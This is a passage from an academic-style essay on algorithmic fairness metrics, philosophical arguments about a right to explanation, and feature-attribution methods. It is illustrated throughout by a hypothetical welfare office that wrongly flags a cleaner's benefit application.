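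Other critics doubt that even calibration is necessary for fairness. Loi and Heitz (2022), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, argue that violating it is unfair in some cases but not in others, so a single example cannot support a general conclusion. *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* points out that people do not usually call ordinary hiring unfair merely because it is uncalibrated, and sees no reason to judge algorithms differently.

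Benjamin Eva's objection uses an algorithm that scores drivers on their credit record alone. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (Hu, 2024) reproduces his figures, which assume four groups of equal size.

| Drivers | Risk score | Actual risk |
|---|---|---|
| Young, good credit | 5% | 3.75% |
| Young, bad credit | 10% | 3.75% |
| Old, good credit | 5% | 2.5% |
| Old, bad credit | 10% | 5% |

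The scores are not calibrated by age, because among drivers who score 5 per cent the old are safer than the young, and among those who score 10 per cent the old are more dangerous. But the two errors cancel out. Young and old drivers have the same average score and the same average risk, so Eva thinks the algorithm favours neither group. He proposes a criterion called base rate tracking, which requires the difference between two groups' average scores to match the difference between their base rates, and the algorithm meets it because both differences are zero.

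Eva's criterion, base rate tracking, is less demanding than calibration, but it still conflicts with equalised odds. Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024) prove in *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds* that an algorithm cannot satisfy both except in trivial cases. Base rate tracking also requires scores to differ whenever base rates do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions this requirement with the example of airport security, where people think it fair to screen everybody's bags although some travellers pose more risk than others. Hu objects that averages do little to help an individual. An old driver with good credit gets the same score as a more dangerous young driver, and it does not help him that old drivers with bad credit get lower scores than their risk warrants.

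Hu's more general objection, which also applies to calibration, is that everybody belongs to many groups, and the same score can correspond to different risks in different groups. She imagines Emily, a 20-year-old white woman whose score of 8 is supposed to indicate an 80 per cent risk. The scores are calibrated by race and by age but not by sex. Among people who score 8, the risk is indeed 80 per cent for white people and for 20-year-olds, but it is 67.5 per cent for women and 70 per cent for 20-year-old white women. We cannot tell from calibration by race which figure is Emily's. Statisticians call this the reference class problem. Calibrating the scores for every possible group would solve it, but this is possible only with a perfect predictor, because for any other predictor one could define a group that contains just the people it gets wrong.

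A defender of calibration could reply that it is meant only to protect people from unfairness based on their membership of a particular group. Hu answers that a model usually combines many features of a person, so a bad score for Emily does not show that the model got her wrong because she is a woman. Hu seems right that calibration cannot guarantee what an individual's score means, but that does not mean officials can ignore miscalibration once they find it. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) treats miscalibration as a matter of degree and measures it. If a score of 30 per cent actually meant 45 per cent in one district, the office would have good reason to correct it, whatever other groups the district's applicants belonged to.

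### Errors weighed with equal care

Hellman (2020) argues in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* that metrics such as predictive parity concern what to believe about a person, whereas fairness usually concerns what to do. She imagines a juror who is 75 per cent sure that John punched Bill. The juror should acquit John in a criminal trial but find him liable if Bill sues. The juror's belief is the same in both cases, but convicting an innocent person is far worse than acquitting a guilty one, while the two possible mistakes in a civil case are about equally bad.

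Hellman's measure, error ratio parity, concerns how an algorithm trades one type of mistake against the other. It requires the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate to be the same in each group. In ProPublica's figures for COMPAS, this ratio is about 1.6 for Black defendants and 0.5 for white defendants. It looks as if the tool were set up to avoid missing Black reoffenders and to avoid wrongly flagging white defendants.

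Hellman treats unequal error ratios as a sign of unfairness but not proof of it, because error rates also depend on the mix of risks in each group. She thinks unequal ratios give officials a reason to spend more on checking the data and to ask whether their decisions compound an earlier injustice. Suppose prisoners who suffered abuse as children reoffend more often, and a parole board counts this against them. The prediction may be accurate, but the board compounds the injustice by penalizing prisoners for having been abused.

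An auditor who uses this measure has to distinguish error counts from error rates. In the welfare example, the model makes 10 false positives and 20 false negatives in group A, and 4 false positives and 8 false negatives in group B. The ratio of the counts is one to two in both groups, so the model looks even-handed. But Hellman defines her measure by rates, and the ratio of the rates is one to two in A and one to eight in B, which looks suspicious.

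Babic and Johnson King (2023), in *Algorithmic fairness and resentment*, argue that fairness depends on how much a decision-maker cares about people from one group relative to another, and that unequal concern leads to different decision thresholds. A simple calculation shows how. Write r for the risk that an application is faulty, D for the harm of delaying an honest applicant and M for the harm of missing a faulty application. An office that wants to minimise expected harm should flag the application when r × M is greater than (1 − r) × D, or in other words when

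r > D / (D + M)

If the two harms are equal, the threshold is 50 per cent. If officials cared only a third as much about delays to people in A, their threshold for A would fall to 25 per cent, and they would also flag the 60 people there whose risk is one in three.

According to the encyclopaedia, Babic and Johnson King treat a difference in the ratio of false positives to false negatives as prima facie evidence of unequal concern. An auditor who can find out the threshold has better evidence, because the threshold, unlike the ratio, does not vary with the mix of risks.

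Equal concern for each group can also require different thresholds. According to the encyclopaedia, Robert Long thinks that fairness means valuing the risk and cost of error equally for each group, so the threshold should vary if the same mistake hurts one group more. Suppose people in A, unlike those in B, have no savings, so that a six-week delay does four times as much harm in A as missing a faulty application does. By the formula, the threshold for A should rise to 80 per cent, and the office would then flag nobody in A. Long does not think that justice requires equal false positive rates. According to Hu, he argues that people in the group with the higher rate can complain that the algorithm made a mistake, but the rate alone does not show that it exposed them to a higher risk because of their group.

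The legal scholar Aziz Huq objects to comparing only the people an algorithm scores. Much violent crime happens within racial groups, so detaining more Black defendants may also protect Black victims, and he would weigh the harms and benefits for the whole group. Hellman disagrees and gives the example of an exam. An A is right about three-quarters of the time for both sexes, but 60 of the 66 well-prepared women get one, compared with 16 of the 38 well-prepared men. She thinks that if this is unfair to those men, a benefit to other men who never sat the exam does not make up for it. By the same reasoning, the office could not answer the cleaner's complaint by spending what it saves on other people in group A.

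### Groups with a history

The groups in Hedden's rooms example have no history, and some philosophers think this makes the example a poor guide to justice between real groups. Lazar and Stone, whose view the encyclopaedia summarises, think a model is unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its users could improve its accuracy for that group without unreasonably worsening predictions for others. On their view, using such a model reinforces unjust structures, especially if earlier injustice caused its poor performance. The relevant metric is the difference in accuracy between groups, but whether that difference is unfair depends on facts about the groups.

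The welfare model is right about 70 of the 100 people in group A and 88 of the 100 in B. That gap alone is not very informative, since a model that never flagged anybody would be right about 50 and 80. Lazar and Stone would also need to know whether people in A are disadvantaged and whether better data would help. Zhang (2022) is more sceptical and argues in *Affirmative Algorithms* that most prominent metrics equalise some form of accuracy, and that equal accuracy is hard to measure and not enough for equal justice.

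Grant, who defends a version of equalised odds, describes a related problem called evidentiary unfairness. People from disadvantaged groups often have fewer of the features that predict good outcomes. A creditworthy person in a poor neighbourhood, for example, has trouble showing a lender that she differs from her neighbours. The cleaner may be in this position. If the model uses steady wages to predict whether an application is reliable, she cannot provide that evidence, however carefully she fills in the form.

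Hedden would attribute this unfairness to society, or to how officials use the scores, and would leave the algorithm unchanged. He compares the case to charging drivers who enter a city at rush hour. The charge falls hardest on the poor, but he thinks it is better to cut their taxes than to complicate the scheme with exemptions. *Proceed with Caution* disagrees. It argues that even procedural justice requires people to consider background social structures when they decide which cases are alike, so designers should take account of the effects of structural injustice. Hedden's solution is attractive when someone will actually provide the separate remedy, such as the tax cut, but the welfare office usually has no power to do so, and the cleaner needs the money now.

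Hu and Kohler-Hausmann question whether an auditor can separate race or sex from everything else about a person, as many of these comparisons assume. Suppose an employer's algorithm is not given applicants' sex but learns that people who studied mathematics make good programmers. Society steers men towards mathematics and women away from it. If being steered this way is part of what it is to be a man, the algorithm is not really blind to sex. The argument also raises a problem for Beigang's proposal to test metrics on matched pairs of people who are alike except in the protected trait. If having a low income is part of what it is to belong to a racial group in a certain society, matching people on income removes some of what the auditor wanted to study.

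Weinberger replies that researchers can still analyse discrimination causally if they focus on the signals of race or sex. The encyclopaedia distinguishes the strong conclusion that metrics built on group labels reveal nothing about fairness between real groups from the modest conclusion that people who use such metrics must defend their definition of the group. The modest conclusion is easier to accept, because although ethnicity may be more than an entry on a form, it would still be worth knowing that honest people with one entry wait for their money four times as often as those with another.

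### Wrongs that involve no comparison

The complaints so far have all been comparative, but the cleaner also has a non-comparative one, that the office misjudged her. The encyclopaedia distinguishes the complaint that a system is too inaccurate in general from the complaint that a generally accurate system misjudged a particular person. Overall accuracy is relevant to the first, but group statistics cannot show whether a particular person was misjudged.

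Hellman doubts that people have a right to the most accurate test available. That seems reasonable, since better tests cost money and no test is perfect. But the cleaner doesn't need to claim that right. The office relied on an old employment record that she could have corrected in a minute. Danielle Citron's work on due process suggests a better basis for her complaint, which is that some decisions require a process that lets the person be heard and challenge the result.

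Mistakes can also be arbitrary. Suppose several borrowers called Jamila happen to have defaulted in a bank's training data, so its model learns to reject people with that name. *Fairness and Artificial Intelligence* explains that Creel and Hellman distinguish three meanings of "arbitrary": unpredictable, unconstrained by rules, and irrational. They think such arbitrariness is not in itself a moral problem, but they worry about systemic exclusion. If every lender uses the same model, or different models trained on the same faulty data, Jamila cannot borrow anywhere. An audit of one bank would miss this, because finding it requires comparing decisions across lenders. The concern is stronger for a welfare office, which has no competitors, so one arbitrary rule there can exclude a person completely.

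Another complaint is that using a model means judging individuals by statistics about people who resemble them. Taken literally, this complaint would rule out nearly all prediction, by humans as well as machines. Some philosophers therefore ask only for finer-grained information. Others, such as Eidelson, permit generalisations about groups if the decision-maker also considers how a person's own choices set her apart. Schauer and Lippert-Rasmussen argue, by contrast, that equality sometimes requires officials to treat everyone the same despite individual differences.

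Eggert's objection concerns who or what decides. According to the encyclopaedia's summary, Eggert argues that machines are not constrained by moral duties and lack "moral receptiveness", the ability to appreciate the moral dimension of what they do. No metric measures this ability. Lobel and Sunstein reply that algorithms can make decisions fairer by reducing human bias. This is a good argument for consulting an algorithm, but it does not fully answer Eggert's objection, because a decision can be unbiased even if nobody has considered how it will affect the person. In the welfare office, a member of staff stops the payment. Whether that satisfies Eggert presumably depends on whether staff think about the applicant and may depart from the score, or simply act on it.

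### Judging the institution

Green (2022), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, argues that the standard metrics express formal equality, which means treating people alike according to their characteristics at the moment of decision. A university that judges everybody by the same grades and test scores satisfies it, even if Black applicants went to worse schools. Green prefers substantive equality, which aims to remove the social hierarchies that produce such differences. He recommends reducing the disparities that exist before a decision and the harm that follows for people who are judged unfavourably. Neither reform requires choosing between calibration and equal error rates, so he thinks reformers can escape the impossibility result.

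An official could object that this does not help with the applications the office must decide now, since the office cannot end discrimination in the labour market and still needs a threshold. Green's second recommendation partly answers this objection, because the office controls what happens to people after they are flagged.

Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, makes the broader criticism that the statistical properties of an algorithm have "at best a nebulous relationship with real-world outcomes for people". Even if ProPublica had found no racial disparity in COMPAS, he argues, people would still have to ask whether a state may detain someone for a crime he has not committed. Narayanan also describes hiring software that vendors advertise as having passed bias audits, although, as far as he knows, they have never let outsiders test whether it predicts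 job performance. One such tool gave the same video of a candidate a much higher score after testers digitally added a bookshelf or a pair of glasses. It could do this equally to every ethnic group and still pass a fairness test.

A narrow metric can still detect a real wrong, as some of Narayanan's own examples show. Amazon abandoned a tool for screening CVs after finding that it was gender-biased. British police changed a risk assessment tool because of concerns that it disproportionately flagged people from poorer neighbourhoods. Narayanan says there are few such cases and that public scrutiny was necessary, but he accepts that metrics can serve as diagnostics. This is close to Hellman's view that if error ratios differ, so that honest people in group A wait more often than those in group B, somebody should find out why.

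Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, argues from an economist's perspective that most definitions of fairness reflect the interests of the decision-maker. A profit-maximising employer should hire everyone whose expected contribution exceeds the wage. A standard test for discrimination in this hiring compares the average productivity of the people hired from each group, which is essentially predictive parity. Similarly, equal precision at the welfare office means that investigators' visits uncover faulty applications equally often in both groups, which a manager with too few investigators would want anyway.

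In Kasy's example, a company's algorithm declines to promote Lakisha because she is likely to have children and Jamal because he probably has elderly relatives to care for. An economist finds no discrimination, since the algorithm maximises profit. Kasy would instead estimate how the promotions affect everyone's welfare and give more weight to people who are worse off. He still sees a use for bias measures, because bias may be one of the causes of inequality that policy can change. His approach has a weakness where people have rights to what is being distributed. A system could raise total welfare, even with extra weight for people who are worse off, and still withhold money that the cleaner is legally entitled to.

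### The applicant's case

The five accounts disagree about whether the model treated the cleaner unfairly compared with people in group B. Hedden and Eva would find no fault in these statistics, because the scores are calibrated and their averages of 50 and 20 per cent match the groups' base rates. Hellman would treat the unequal error rates as a warning and investigate why applications from group A are faulty more often. If employers refuse people in A permanent jobs, counting her two employers against her may compound that injustice. Hu would point out that calibration by ethnicity does not establish what the score means for a woman with two jobs. The complaint about her employment record would be justified even if every statistic were equal for the two groups.

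They also disagree about remedies. Deleting the number of employers from the model would help people who, in Grant's terms, cannot show that they are reliable. But if that number accounts for much of the difference in risk between the groups, the new model might give people in A and B the same score even though applications from A are more often faulty. The scores would then overstate the risk in B relative to A, which Hedden would call unfair to people in B. Hellman suggests letting a model use a protected trait to work out which other features are informative for which group. If having two jobs predicts mistakes in B but not in A, the model could then ignore the cleaner's second job. People who think officials should never take account of ethnicity would object, although Hedden is inclined to give up blindness before calibration where the two conflict.

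Raising the threshold for group A divides people differently. Long could support the change if the delay does more harm to that group. A different threshold may reflect unequal concern for the two groups on Babic and Johnson King's account, so the office would have to show that it was responding to unequal harm. Hedden could also accept the change, because he lists different thresholds among the ways to address injustice without altering the predictions. The change would affect the cleaner only if the new threshold were above her score.

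Paying her while the investigator checks the claim has wider support. It reduces the harm of being flagged, as Green recommends, so the thresholds matter less. It also helps a person with little money, to whom Kasy would give extra weight. But it would not correct her record, and an investigator would still come to her flat and ask who sleeps there. She may object, as Eggert's argument suggests, that somebody should have considered what such a visit would mean to her before ordering it, and prompt payment does not address that objection.

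## Philosophical accounts of transparency and the right to an explanation

Suppose the cleaner rings the welfare office and asks why it stopped her payment. A clerk could give several truthful answers. He could say that the model gives higher scores to people with two employers, or that the office's records don't match her form. He could say that the city council approved the checks because too many mistaken claims were getting through. He could also admit that a private company built the model and that nobody at the office knows how it works.

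The answer the office owes her depends on what the answer is for. She may want to correct a mistake or avoid being flagged again next year. Other residents may want to know whether the office is following the law. The investigator may need to know what raised her score to notice that the score was wrong. Philosophers who defend transparency tend to start from one of these purposes and work out what the office would have to say.

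Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *Can large language models help solve the cost problem*, report a consensus that people have a moral right to an explanation of high-stakes automated decisions about them. That overstates the agreement. Some philosophers deny that there is such a right, and its supporters disagree about what an explanation should contain and who should receive it. (Whether European law already grants one is a separate dispute.)

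### Explanation as a means of self-defence

In *The Right to Explanation*, Vredenburgh (2022) gives the most detailed argument for the right. She follows the philosopher T. M. Scanlon in treating rights as limits on what decision-makers may do. To justify such a limit, one has to show that it protects an important and widespread interest from a real threat, that it does so better than the alternatives, and that nobody could reasonably reject the burdens it imposes.

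Vredenburgh bases the right to an explanation on people's interest in informed self-advocacy. People need to have a say in the rules that govern them, to plan around existing rules, and to hold officials to account for mistakes. She thinks this interest is weighty in institutions that are both hierarchical and hard to avoid. People with little money, for example, cannot avoid the welfare office, whose staff have authority over them and know rules that they don't. Vredenburgh argues that the office's power over them is neither fair nor legitimate unless they can stand up for themselves.

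Opacity threatens this interest. In 2009, Washington, D.C., introduced a model called IMPACT to identify poorly performing teachers. The model was complex and proprietary, and teachers who lost their jobs could not find anyone to explain why. Vredenburgh also applies her argument to paper bureaucracies, because they can be just as opaque, as in Kafka's *The Trial*.

It is harder to show that people need explanations and not just evidence that something went wrong. Vredenburgh discusses Kyle Behm, whom several employers rejected for low-skilled jobs he was qualified to do. A friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest result, on a personality test. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. Vredenburgh argues that most people with the same evidence would not have complained, because they would not have known why employers thought the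 test relevant or what was wrong with that reasoning.

The example also suggests that other applicants may need a lawyer more than an explanation, since Behm's father had evidence and legal training and managed to file a complaint without one. Vredenburgh could reply that a lawyer also has to know a rule, and the reasons for it, to judge whether somebody has misapplied it. A lawyer who knew only that the cleaner had a high score could not tell her whether to send in payslips or challenge the model.

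Vredenburgh would require two kinds of explanation. A normative explanation states the relevant rule and the main reasons for it, which helps people comment on the rule or contest its application. A causal explanation states what people generally have to do to get a certain result, which helps them plan. This second kind covers causes in the world, such as what helps borrowers repay their loans, rather than which input changed the model's output. She thinks this gives people less reason to game the system, because they learn how to become better borrowers rather than how to look like better borrowers.

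The remaining condition is tolerable cost. A detailed explanation may be too hard for most people to use, while a simple one may leave out what they need. Tailoring an explanation to every recipient would be expensive. Vredenburgh proposes a general description of the rules and free expert help in applying it. When Indiana automated decisions about welfare eligibility, people received notices accusing them of "failure to cooperate". Previously, they could phone a caseworker to ask which document or signature was missing.

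Knowing a system's general rules can help people correct its mistakes. Australia's Robodebt system spread people's annual income evenly over the year to check whether they had received too much in benefits, so it sent false debt notices to people with seasonal or irregular work. Once campaigners had publicised this method, people could correct the mistakes without knowing anything more about how the system had handled their case. If the city's model averaged earnings in the same way, the cleaner could object for the same reason. But she could not learn from a general rule that the office had an out-of-date employment record. Vredenburgh allows for more personal explanations where correcting mistakes matters more, and a wrongly stopped benefit seems a clear example.

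She would also forbid institutions from using an opaque procedure to distribute harms or entitlements when the stakes are high and the procedure gives people no opportunity to understand how to comply. She adds that an explanation is of little use without an appeals process.

### Explanations owed to the public

Lazar's *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations* argues that officials owe explanations mainly to the political community, and only partly to the people they decide about. The argument begins with a change in who has power. The head of Northpointe, which makes COMPAS, can now influence bail decisions in many American jurisdictions by telling engineers which understanding of fairness to use. Previously, no individual could influence those decisions without going through legislatures or courts.

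Lazar argues that those who hold such power must use it in the right way as well as for good ends. They must follow known rules, treat like cases alike and answer for mistakes, which he calls procedural legitimacy. They also need authority, the right to use the power at all, which he says comes from the people's authorisation, typically through democratic processes. He adds a publicity requirement, that a reasonably competent citizen must be able to find out whether officials meet these standards.

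To support this claim, Lazar imagines a town that appoints a thousand litter constables at random, in secret, and keeps no record of whom it chose. One of them orders a resident to pick up litter that somebody else dropped. Since the constable cannot prove the appointment, Lazar thinks the town has failed to give the constable authority over the resident. He similarly argues that people do not have an equal relationship with officials if they cannot tell whether those officials are treating them as equals.

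However, the constable needs only a badge to show his authority, so the example supports a public record of who may do what, but not a duty to explain his reasons. Lazar bases that duty on the idea of self-government. Officials act in the community's name, so a community that has no idea why they make their decisions is not fully governing itself. He compares such a community to a person who bases every decision on a horoscope. Her life may go well by luck, but she is less self-determining than someone who makes the same choices and understands them.

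Lazar's requirements cover the whole decision system. Officials should be able to explain which rules it applies, what data it learned from, whether it treats like cases alike, and whether a trivial change in the input would reverse the result. They also need an audit trail that links each decision to somebody with the authority to make it. Robodebt failed the first test because it applied an averaging rule that it should not have used.

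On Lazar's account of legitimacy, officials must be able to explain a decision when the community calls for it, but they do not have to send every citizen an explanation of every decision. If publishing the details would help people cheat, officials can explain them privately to elected representatives. A private briefing for councillors would not help the cleaner, but Lazar's account also includes due process, which would let her see the evidence against her and reply to it.

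Critics argue that accuracy matters more than explanation, since many people would prefer a medical treatment that works to one that doctors can explain. Lazar answers that medicine has advantages that government often lacks. Trials can measure whether a treatment works, patients have reason to trust their doctors, and both want the patient to recover. By contrast, a welfare office that uses a model to detect faulty applications seldom learns which ones the model missed, and it may save money by delaying payments that applicants need.

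### Publishing the design

The office could offer the cleaner a counterfactual explanation, which names a small change in the inputs that would have changed the decision. It might tell her that the model would not have flagged her if she had had one employer. Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency*, accepts that such advice helps people get what they want, but argues that "empowering subjection is still subjection", because the advice also gives the state more power over how they live. They do not learn the reasons behind it, so they have to take it on authority. Pamuk imagines a child protection system that tells parents to move house or give up alcohol if they want to keep their child, which would leave them little choice but to obey.

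Pamuk is also skeptical of full technical disclosure, because it mainly empowers the AI experts who can understand it. She wants governments to justify whole systems by politically set standards that the public can contest.

Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2020), in *Transparency as design publicity*, set out what such a disclosure could contain. They object that a counterfactual explanation takes for granted that an institution may judge people by the features named in the explanation. Their alternative, design publicity, requires the institution to publish the system's goals and moral constraints, how engineers translated these into quantities, and how well the system performs when tested. The institution should also prove that it applies the same rules to everyone, which is technically possible without revealing the rules.

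Their example is a stadium that wants to use face recognition to keep out terrorists. The vendor says the system should prevent attacks without too much disruption, and that engineers trained it to get as many classifications right as possible. That training goal treats admitting a terrorist as no worse than turning away an innocent fan. Security experts can challenge that choice without knowing how the software compares faces. Similarly, if the welfare office published its 50 per cent threshold, residents could ask whether it thinks delaying an honest applicant is as bad as missing a faulty application.

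Loi and colleagues also make the bolder claim that each decision is just, even when the prediction behind it is wrong, if the system pursues justifiable goals well enough and officials apply it consistently. They take this idea from John Rawls, who held that the shares people receive are just if they result from just institutions. Perfect predictions would require information that does not exist, costs too much or invades people's privacy, and making exceptions would be unfair. If a hospital distributes scarce treatment by lottery, for example, its staff may not skip the lottery for the head physician's son.

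This answer is reasonable for an honest applicant whom the model flags on correct data, but not for the cleaner, whose record was false and easy to correct. Loi and colleagues could say a design that allows no corrections was never justified, but then the design's defenders have to consider the procedure around the model as well as the model's error rates.

### A right to justification

Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, think that people need a justification more than an explanation. They distinguish the reasons that motivate an act from the reasons that make it right. In one example, John donates blood because he wants to know whether he has a contagious disease. His motive explains the donation but doesn't justify it, because he could have asked his doctor for a test without putting anyone at risk.

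On one account, software that approximates a complex model after the fact is meant to explain the model's decisions but cannot. A patient who is low in the queue for a kidney would learn more from a moral argument about need, the chance of a successful transplant and how long each patient is likely to live. Understanding a system also does not make it acceptable. If a simple, open algorithm moved patients down the queue for driving a red sports car, people would trust it less once they understood it.

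Babic and colleagues compare their proposal to an appeal, in which a judge assesses the reasons in the trial judge's opinion without asking what really motivated the trial judge. Babic and colleagues accept an exception for evidence of a bribe, but the exception is more important than they suggest. The welfare office could give an excellent defence of checking people with irregular earnings even though the model flagged the cleaner because of a false record, and somebody would have to find out what the model used to discover this.

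Lazar raises a related objection, that justifying a decision does not show that officials reached it properly or had the authority to make it. Babic and colleagues can partly answer this, because they allow a justification to rest on the process as well as the outcome. But justifying the process requires an accurate account of what happened.

### Doubts about a general right

In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue that people have no right to an explanation in most cases. They consider three possible rights: a right to an explanation of a specific bureaucratic decision, a right based on public reason (roughly, the demand that governments justify their power in terms citizens can accept), and a right to a general explanation of an entire system. They argue that each is superfluous, impossible to satisfy, or not the best way to secure what people want from it.

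This challenges Vredenburgh's claim that explanations protect people better than the alternatives. For example, the office could check its employment records against recent tax data before it stopped a payment. That would protect the cleaner from this mistake without an explanation, as well as applicants who never open their letters. Karlan and Kugelberg add that supporters of the right demand more justification for automated decisions than for similar areas of science policy, without good reason.

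Munch and Bjerring concede that an explanation is sometimes the only way to catch an unjustified decision, but think such cases are too rare and scattered to support a right. This is the less convincing part of their argument. A right of appeal can be worth having even if few people need it. Officials also can't tell in advance which decisions contain a mistake that only an explanation would reveal, so they would have to offer explanations widely to catch those few mistakes. Whether this is worthwhile depends partly on what Munch and Bjerring call the cost problem. Vredenburgh thinks general explanations of algorithms require few resources, and if she is right, the rarity of these cases is a weak objection.

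Cordasco and Véliz (2026) identify a problem that would remain even if expert help were free. To help people defend themselves, an explanation has to be reliable, meaning that it tracks the truth, and verifiable, so that somebody else can check it. They argue that both requirements conflict with accuracy when decision-makers have to discover the criteria for a good decision as they go along. For example, if an editor who has learned to recognise promising first novels had to give every rejected author reasons that an outsider could check, she might rely more on the author's previous sales and less on her judgement, and choose worse books. Cordasco and Véliz think AI systems face a similar trade-off, so the interest in self-advocacy cannot by itself support a general right to an explanation.

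Cordasco and Véliz's argument applies more to some of the welfare office's decisions than to others. The law states who qualifies for income support, so officials can give checkable reasons for granting or refusing it without making worse decisions. Choosing whom to investigate is more like the editor's task, because the office has to learn from past cases what tends to accompany mistakes. Even there, they accept that legality, fairness or trust can require a full explanation. Withholding money an applicant is legally entitled to presumably raises a question of legality.

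### Whether accuracy is enough

In *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, Buijsman (2026) argues that results depend on the people who use a system as well as on the system itself. He is replying to some opponents of explanation requirements, who think that a sufficiently accurate system needs no explanation because results are what matter. In one experiment he cites, participants judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. People working alone were right 55.5 per cent of the time. Those who could consult a system with 86 per cent accuracy were right only 53.9 per cent of the time, because they kept their own answer in 72 per cent of disagreements with the system.

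People can also rely on a system too much. In another study, 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job candidates with an AI system's help. Those with an 85 per cent accurate system did worse and put in less effort than those with a 75 per cent accurate one. A welfare investigator with a very good model might similarly stop checking the records behind a flag.

These studies show that a more accurate model does not guarantee better decisions, but not that explanations would help. Buijsman acknowledges that common explanation methods have made little or no difference in experiments. He suspects that the methods failed to make the systems understandable, since participants who saw the explanations were no better at predicting what the system would do. That is plausible, but it leaves him with only a few favourable results. In one, people solving puzzles with a chatbot relied on it less if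 it explained its answers, while those who saw only answers kept relying on it after its accuracy fell.

Buijsman has a stronger argument about correcting mistakes. A person may accept all the facts in her file and still think that the official drew the wrong conclusion from them. She cannot challenge the reasoning unless she knows what it was. But Buijsman accepts that the argument from outcomes would favour using an opaque system if it produced better results despite these problems.

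His practical suggestion is to require an explanation of the decision and let the model remain opaque. He describes a health insurer that automatically pays claims that score high enough and sends the rest to employees, who assess them without AI. Every rejected claimant can therefore ask a person for reasons. The welfare office could copy this arrangement, but the cleaner would still lose six weeks' income if the office withheld payment while she waited for a caseworker. The caseworker could explain the decision but not why the model had put her in the queue.

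### What the office would have to say

None of these philosophers discusses this particular office, but their arguments imply different disclosures.

| Purpose | To the flagged applicant | To the public | To an auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-advocacy | The rule behind the check, the reasons for it, what generally prevents mistakes, and access to a free adviser | Proposed rules and the reasons for them, in time to comment | Decisions across many applicants, so that patterns of unfairness are visible |
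| Legitimacy | The evidence against her and a chance to reply | The rules, the kinds of data, and who authorised the system | A trail from each decision to a responsible official, and tests of whether small changes reverse it |
| Design publicity | Proof that the office applied the same rules to her as to everyone else | The system's goals, its definition of fairness and its error rates | The test data, the performance results and any changes after retraining |
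| Justifiability | Moral reasons for delaying payment to someone in her position | Why the benefits of the checks outweigh the harms, and why their distribution is acceptable | Outcomes for different groups, to see whether those reasons hold up |
| Better outcomes | The caseworker's reasons, in enough detail to challenge them | How staff use the model and how people can contest decisions | The accuracy of final decisions, with and without the model |

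Karlan and Kugelberg would let the office leave out much of this if other safeguards worked better. Cordasco and Véliz would ask whether legality, fairness or trust required each explanation, and would not accept self-advocacy as a sufficient reason for all of them.

To solve her immediate problem, the cleaner needs much less information than the table contains. The office could tell her which employment record it relied on and how to correct it, without describing the model, and she might then get her money within days. But she would still not know why the city regards a second job as grounds for suspicion, and residents need to know that before they can decide whether the checks should continue.

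## What technical transparency methods disclose

To tell the cleaner what raised her score, a clerk would first have to find out, and researchers in explainable AI (XAI) develop methods for this. The welfare office could use a model simple enough for people to read, or keep a complex model and run a second program that explains its predictions. It could also publish a description of the model as a whole.

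To keep the arithmetic short, suppose the score depends only on how many employers an applicant has and whether her form matches the office's employment record. The cleaner has two employers, and her form doesn't match because the record is out of date. The office flags every score above 50 per cent.

| | Form matches the record | Form does not match |
|---|---|---|
| One employer | 15% | 45% |
| Two employers | 35% | 75% |

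### Models simple enough to read

This table is the whole model, so the cleaner could look up her own score and see what would have changed it. *Bridging the Transparency Gap* (Gyevnar, Ferguson and Schafer, 2023) calls a model interpretable if a reasonably skilled person can follow how it gets from input to output without a separate explanation. An explanation taken directly from such a model's workings is true to the decision by design. A post hoc explanation, which a second program infers afterwards, may distort what caused the decision.

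Larger models are harder to read. A table for 30 yes-or-no questions would have more than a billion cells. Developers could instead use a points system, in which each answer adds a fixed number of points, but such a system could not reproduce even this small table. A second employer adds 20 points if the form matches the record and 30 if it doesn't.

Gyevnar and colleagues say that readable models are usually less accurate. *Tensions Between the Proxies of Human Values in AI* (Datta, Nissani and colleagues, 2022) notes that other researchers question this trade-off, and that many practitioners choose complex models because they seem easier to use off the shelf. An office that withholds people's income should at least compare readable and complex models before giving up a readable one.

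### Sharing out the blame

Feature attribution, which assigns each input a share of the credit or blame for a prediction, also works on complex models. Many popular methods use a formula that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. Here the players are the inputs, and the winnings are the difference between the cleaner's score and a reference applicant's score.

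In this example, the reference applicant has one employer and a matching record, and scores 15 per cent. The program changes this applicant's details to the cleaner's one at a time and records how much the score rises with each change. The size of each rise depends on the order of the changes, so the program averages over every order.

| Order of changes | Rise from second employer | Rise from mismatch |
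|---|---|---|
| Employer first | 20 points (15 to 35) | 40 points (35 to 75) |
| Mismatch first | 30 points (45 to 75) | 30 points (15 to 45) |
| Average | 25 points | 35 points |

The two shares add up to the 60 points between the reference score and hers. For a model with d inputs, the share of input i is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other inputs, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. v(S) is the score when only the inputs in S have the cleaner's values. The fraction is the chance that exactly the inputs in S come before i in a random order.

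Sarpong and Commey (2026) explain in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the Shapley value is the only rule that meets four conditions: the shares add up to the total, interchangeable inputs get equal shares, an input that never makes a difference gets nothing, and if two games are added together, so are the shares. An exact calculation for d inputs needs 2^d scores, so with more than about 20 inputs, programs generally have to estimate the result.

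The conditions do not determine which reference applicant to use. If the office compares the cleaner with somebody who also has two employers but whose record matches, all 40 points are attributed to the mismatch and none to her second job. Sarpong and Commey give a similar example and point out that both attributions are valid because they answer different questions. But if the cleaner saw only the one that assigns all the points to the mismatch, she would not learn that her second job had counted against her.

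Programs must also fill in the details they treat as unknown. Many fill them in with values picked at random from other applicants, which can produce combinations that hardly exist, such as a 19-year-old with 40 years of pension contributions. The explanation then partly describes how the model scores unrealistic applicants.

### The smallest change that would have helped

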